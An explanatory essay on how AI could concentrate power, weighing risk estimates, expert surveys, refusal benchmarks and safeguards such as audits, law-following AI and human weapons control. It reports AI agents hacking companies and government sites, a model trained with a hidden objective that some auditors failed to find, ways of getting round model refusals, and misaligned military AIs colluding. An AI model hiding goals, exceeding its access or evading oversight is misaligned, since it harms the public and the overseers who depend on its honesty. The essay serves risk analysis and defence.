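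Events in 2026 fit this ranking. The US government forced Anthropic to shut off its best models in June. When Anthropic refused the military's terms in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within hours, so a president who wants a partner needs only one willing company. The reasoning behind the 8 percent is less secure, because a government can stop only what it knows about, and officials learn about unreleased models mostly from the companies that make them.

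The total deserves much less trust than the ranking. If a route to power has five steps that must all succeed, and each has a 60 percent chance, the whole route has about an 8 percent chance. At 70 percent per step it has a 17 percent chance, and at 50 percent it has a 3 percent chance. Nobody can reliably tell 60 percent from 70 percent for events that have never happened. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

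The two assumptions matter as well. Without them, the chance of reaching this outcome through superintelligence is

0.23 × *s* × *a*

where *s* is the chance that superintelligence arrives this century and *a* is the chance that, if it does, it obeys its controllers. Someone who puts *s* at 80 percent and *a* at 50 percent should expect such an outcome with a probability of about 9 percent. Better alignment research would raise *a*, and with it the danger from a small group, while lowering the danger from AI that obeys nobody.

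Controlling the future is also different from destroying a large part of humanity. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Forethought's Rose Hadshar described an America in which candidates win elections by offering people the nicest material benefits. Voters accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. Such a country could fit nonplus's description even if nobody were killed. If one in ten of these small groups went on to kill more than 45 million people, the chance of a record death toll by this route would be 2.3 percent on the same assumptions, but there is no evidence on which to base the one-in-ten figure.

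### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how a much larger group answered a looser question in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts from many countries considered 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and explain their reasons, then read each other's answers and may revise their own. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

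"Power centralization" came fourth. The table shows the five highest ratings, with the average probability experts gave to a catastrophe by 2030. The last column gives that probability if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
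| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent | 5–10 percent |

The gap between first and fourth place is 0.02 points, so the order of the top four means nothing. Each expert also picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 percent of the experts, and power centralization came second, with 23.5 percent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the experts were clearly worried about power centralization, although about three-quarters of them left it out of their top three.

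The 18 percent covers more than mass killing. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, which a single hurricane can cause, or an outcome such as "authoritarian lock-in". The description of the risk also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. As a share of humanity, 800 million deaths is close to the number the Mongols may have killed. The largest such tournament was held in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so its forecasters knew nothing of today's systems.

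With precautions, experts' estimates of the risk from power centralization fell by about two-fifths, and their estimates of the risk from competition fell by more than half. One expert called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

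### AI that obeys the law before its owner

Most proposals try to replace the check that human helpers used to provide. *AI-enabled coups* recommends setting rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several institutions the power to intervene. The most direct proposal is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, even from its owner. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025).

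Training AI models to refuse illegal orders could, if it worked, restrain a ruler better than soldiers' consciences do. Suppose an illegal order needs a hundred people, who decide independently and each have a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses, and perhaps warns somebody, is 99.4 percent. A hundred copies of one AI model in the same situation would tend to decide alike, so if each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that any refused could be as low as 5 percent. No army has ever been able to count on every soldier to refuse an illegal order, but all hundred copies would refuse if developers trained the model to do so reliably.

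The main objection to training AI to obey the law is that powerful people can change the law. Hitler got most of his dictatorial powers from an act that the German parliament passed in March 1933, with stormtroopers in the building. An AI that followed German law would have obeyed him afterwards. Constitutional limits could help, but someone would still have to interpret the constitution during a crisis, and courts packed by a leader would rule in that leader's favor. A company or government that can train AI to obey the law can also retrain it to stop doing so.

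Some companies have written similar rules themselves. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such projects have always needed. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, which leaves out some specialised ones. In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI opposes using AI to erode participation in civic life. Companies can rewrite their own rules whenever they like, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec around the start of November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #193*).

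### How models respond to people who want power

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested how 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, respond to users who ask for help with shifting power. They used 576 requests of three kinds:

- In self-empowerment, the user gains power without taking it from anyone.
- In disempowerment, the user wants someone else to lose power but gains none.
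- In a power grab, the user gains power by taking it from someone else, for example by winning a promotion that displaces a superior.

Another 192 requests involved no shift of power but touched on topics that models often refuse, such as dark fiction. The team also varied the language, the nationality of the people involved, and whether the user was a person or an AI agent. Another AI model sorted the resulting 495,936 answers into refusals and help. On a sample of 60, its sorting matched the majority of human judges 88 percent of the time.

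On average, the 24 models refused 3 percent of requests for self-empowerment, 15 percent for disempowerment and 24 percent for power grabs. They refused 20 percent of the requests that shifted no power. Every model refused power grabs most often of the three kinds and self-empowerment least often. The models refused 14 percent of power grabs against an individual and 41 percent of those against a whole society. They were also more likely to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, whichever country had built the model, but the refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points.

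Users who said they were AI agents had about twice the odds of being refused. That could slow down a small group that used thousands of agents, unless the agents pretended to be human.

These results are mildly encouraging, because models seem to distinguish ambition from domination. But refusal rates for requests that shifted power ranged from 1 percent for the most permissive model to 35 percent for the strictest, so a user refused by one model can try another company's. In a preliminary check of eight models, Martorell and colleagues also compared responses with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning made refusals less common.

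A higher refusal rate is not always better, because a model that refused to help with any attempt to take power would protect whoever was already in charge. The requests specified no illegal or harmful methods, and opposition parties also try to take power from the people who have it.

*PowerBench* tests the versions of models that customers get. The head of an AI company could use a version that was never trained to refuse, and a government could demand one in a contract. The results are therefore better evidence of what ambitious customers could get the models to do than of what the few people who control the models could.

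### Outside audits and the White House pledge

Outside auditors could check whether such a version exists and who uses it, and search training data for signs of a hidden loyalty. Outsiders have already corrected one company's account of its own AI. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked another company. METR's investigation the next month showed that things were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

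How much auditors find depends on what the company shows them. In an experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model without access to its inner workings or training data, failed. Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold such access, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence in METR's review of its research in October.

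Auditors also can't read everything. If they examine a random share *q* of the sessions in which staff use an AI system, and a plot takes *k* sessions, the chance that they see at least one of those sessions is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If auditors read a random 1 percent of sessions, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing part of a plot that takes 300 sessions, but only a 5 percent chance if it takes five. They would still have to recognise it. Audits therefore protect better against a long campaign of misuse than against a sudden one.

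The White House has left audits to the AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the document because it only recommends internal controls, has the companies' own boards do the audits, and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or punishing violations. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and of the agency that regulates American stock markets without the company noticing at the time.

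A public promise can still embarrass a company that breaks it, and employees can cite it when they object to an order. But a board is a poor check on a chief executive who controls most of the votes. And the pledge applies to companies, whereas nonplus attributes most of the danger to heads of government.

Companies have been franker about risks when the law penalizes them for hiding them. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose serious risks, and can face lawsuits if it doesn't. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Mowshowitz also reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out a five-part plan for AI legislation. Such a law could require audits that a company couldn't refuse, although a company that proposes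 it may also hope to burden its rivals.

### Selling the models that companies use themselves

Another way to limit insiders is to require companies to offer a model for sale soon after their own staff begin using it. Rivals, officials and researchers could then see what it can do and use it to defend themselves. If capability doubled every month, shortening the delay from three months to one would reduce the insiders' advantage from eightfold to twofold.

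Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as equal to that of a nation state. Had Anthropic sold the model to everyone at once, criminals could have used it before software makers had fixed the flaws it found. Instead, through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software. That was probably safer, but it also let a private company decide who could use a model with such powerful hacking abilities.

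Buying a model doesn't give a customer the owner's resources, either. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says many people expect the leading projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than a person. A customer who could afford a hundred copies could not compete with a company that ran a million. A sales rule would therefore need to limit how much of its own computing power a company could keep for internal use. Nobody has worked out how to set such a limit without crippling ordinary research.

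### Several competing developers

Power is still spread fairly widely. According to 80,000 Hours, no country receives more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company receives as much as 1 percent. Competition between AI developers helps keep it that way, because customers can leave a company that abuses its position and rivals have systems good enough to resist it.

But competition helps only if the other developers can stop one that falls under a plotter's control. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of this.

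| Number of developers | Risk if the plotter needs all of them | Risk if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 27 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

With five developers, a plan to control all AI is almost hopeless. But a plan that needs only one developer, such as building a biological weapon or arming a president, is four times as likely to find one that will cooperate as it would be if there were only one developer. These estimates assume that each developer's chance of cooperating is independent, which would not hold if a president pressured every company in the country at once.

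Competition adds to the danger by encouraging companies to cut corners. The experts in the Delphi study rated competition as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities. Cotra says that developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems may share faults. She thinks that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments.

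Still, if nonplus is right about the largest risks, merging the developers into a single national project would make matters worse, because it would put them all under the head of government's control, which a would-be autocrat would otherwise have to do himself.

### Courts and legislatures with their own AI

Elected leaders can use AI to outplan the institutions meant to restrain them. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi, another 80,000 Hours interviewer, that several branches of government should therefore have access to the best AI systems. She is hopeful partly because people have been thinking about checks and balances for centuries. She also favours AI tools that help people make sense of what is happening.

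A legislature with such tools could search thousands of regulations for hidden transfers of power, or compare a president's stated reasons for declaring an emergency with the evidence. A court could review ten thousand similar decisions instead of one. These uses would partly address Rozenshtein's worry that a president with AI could direct the whole bureaucracy while Congress still worked at human speed.

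Better analysis from AI does not give courts or legislatures the means to enforce their decisions. American courts rely on marshals who belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A legislature whose majority supports the president may not want to know what its AI has found. A president who can order a company to shut off its models could also try to cut off Congress during a dispute. To keep its access, a legislature would need its own computers, its own copy of the model and staff who could run it.

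Despite these limits, this is among the safest proposals, because it spreads only knowledge of the law and of government conduct, which can't kill anyone. It applies to heads of government as well as companies. It would help most before a leader had taken control of the other institutions, while their members still had time to act on a warning.

### Human control of weapons

If a person must approve every attack, soldiers keep the chance to refuse. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with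 AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

These statements were broader than Xi and Joe Biden's agreement two years earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can easily check whether the other keeps such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day attack without it the next. Each side may also fear that it will lose a battle by waiting for a human.

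A person who approves attacks may have little real control over them. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza that a system called Lavender had marked. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database.

The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify how many humans, so it covers Arendt's man with the push button. To protect people from a small group, a rule would have to require the consent of many people who knew enough to object and did not all owe their jobs to one leader. For example, it could require a minimum number of soldiers in each unit, or divide control of armed machines between commanders who report to different authorities. Such a rule would make armed forces slower, so governments are most likely to accept it for policing their own citizens, where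 speed matters least and human refusal has done the most good.

### Checking the few or arming the many

Several of these safeguards work by giving more people access to powerful AI. Page (2026) makes a hopeful case for this in *AI and democracy*. Citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI makes repression faster and cheaper for autocrats, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

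The same access would also help people who want to kill. Borretti (2026) points out in *Possible Futures* that users can remove the refusals from an open model, or get around a commercial model's refusals by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Disaster might not require bad intentions, since AI could help a legitimate laboratory run many more experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and one of those viruses could escape.

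Borretti sorts possible futures by how many superintelligent systems follow their operators' wishes. One such system leads to a world state, a few lead to concentrated power, and many lead to what he calls "MAD World", after mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose. Neither condition would hold for an anonymous group that released a disease.

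Cotra describes how wide access to AI could return power to a few people. If cheap drones could hunt down anyone, she argues, people might need AI surveillance and drone police for protection. Whoever supplied the police would then have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent. Bostrom's argument about a vulnerable world supports a similar conclusion.

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *n* be the number of independent groups that have some dangerous ability. Suppose that the yearly risk of one group using it to dominate the others is *a*/*n*, so that it falls as more groups can resist, and that each group has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. When these risks are small, the total is roughly

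*a*/*n* + *pn*

This is lowest when *n* is the square root of *a*/*p*. The table uses invented figures, with *a* at 10 percent.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe per group | Safest number of groups | Total yearly risk at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.2 percent |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 0.02 percent |

How many groups should have an AI ability depends on how dangerous it is. Almost nobody can cause a catastrophe with software that checks politicians' claims, so everyone should have it. Only a few closely supervised laboratories should be able to use AI to design viruses. Even with the right number of groups, the most dangerous abilities carry the highest total risk, because it isn't safe to either concentrate or spread them.

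Developers can follow this approach only if they can separate a model's abilities. They already try to do this by blocking dangerous biology for ordinary users but allowing it for approved researchers. The tricks Borretti describes weaken those blocks, and a company's leaders can always keep the complete model for themselves. Outside auditors would therefore matter most for the abilities that only a few people are allowed to use.

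Hacking falls somewhere in between, because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Giving it to defenders first, as Project Glasswing did, makes sense if they use the time well. Their head start is short, because the best open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking after six or seven months. In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in code-breaking and hacking. Mowshowitz warns that such new abilities could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That lead helps keep the abilities from people who would misuse them, but it protects the public only while the few people who control the leading models behave well.

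Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book for preventing anyone from building superintelligence. They mainly fear AI that nobody can control, but a halt would also deny a small group the most powerful tool it could have. Countries would have to monitor large collections of AI chips everywhere, including each other's. Monitoring chips is far less intrusive than monitoring people, and chips are easier to find than software because few factories can make the best ones. But a government that cheated would gain the lead that the halt was meant to prevent, and existing AI would remain in use.
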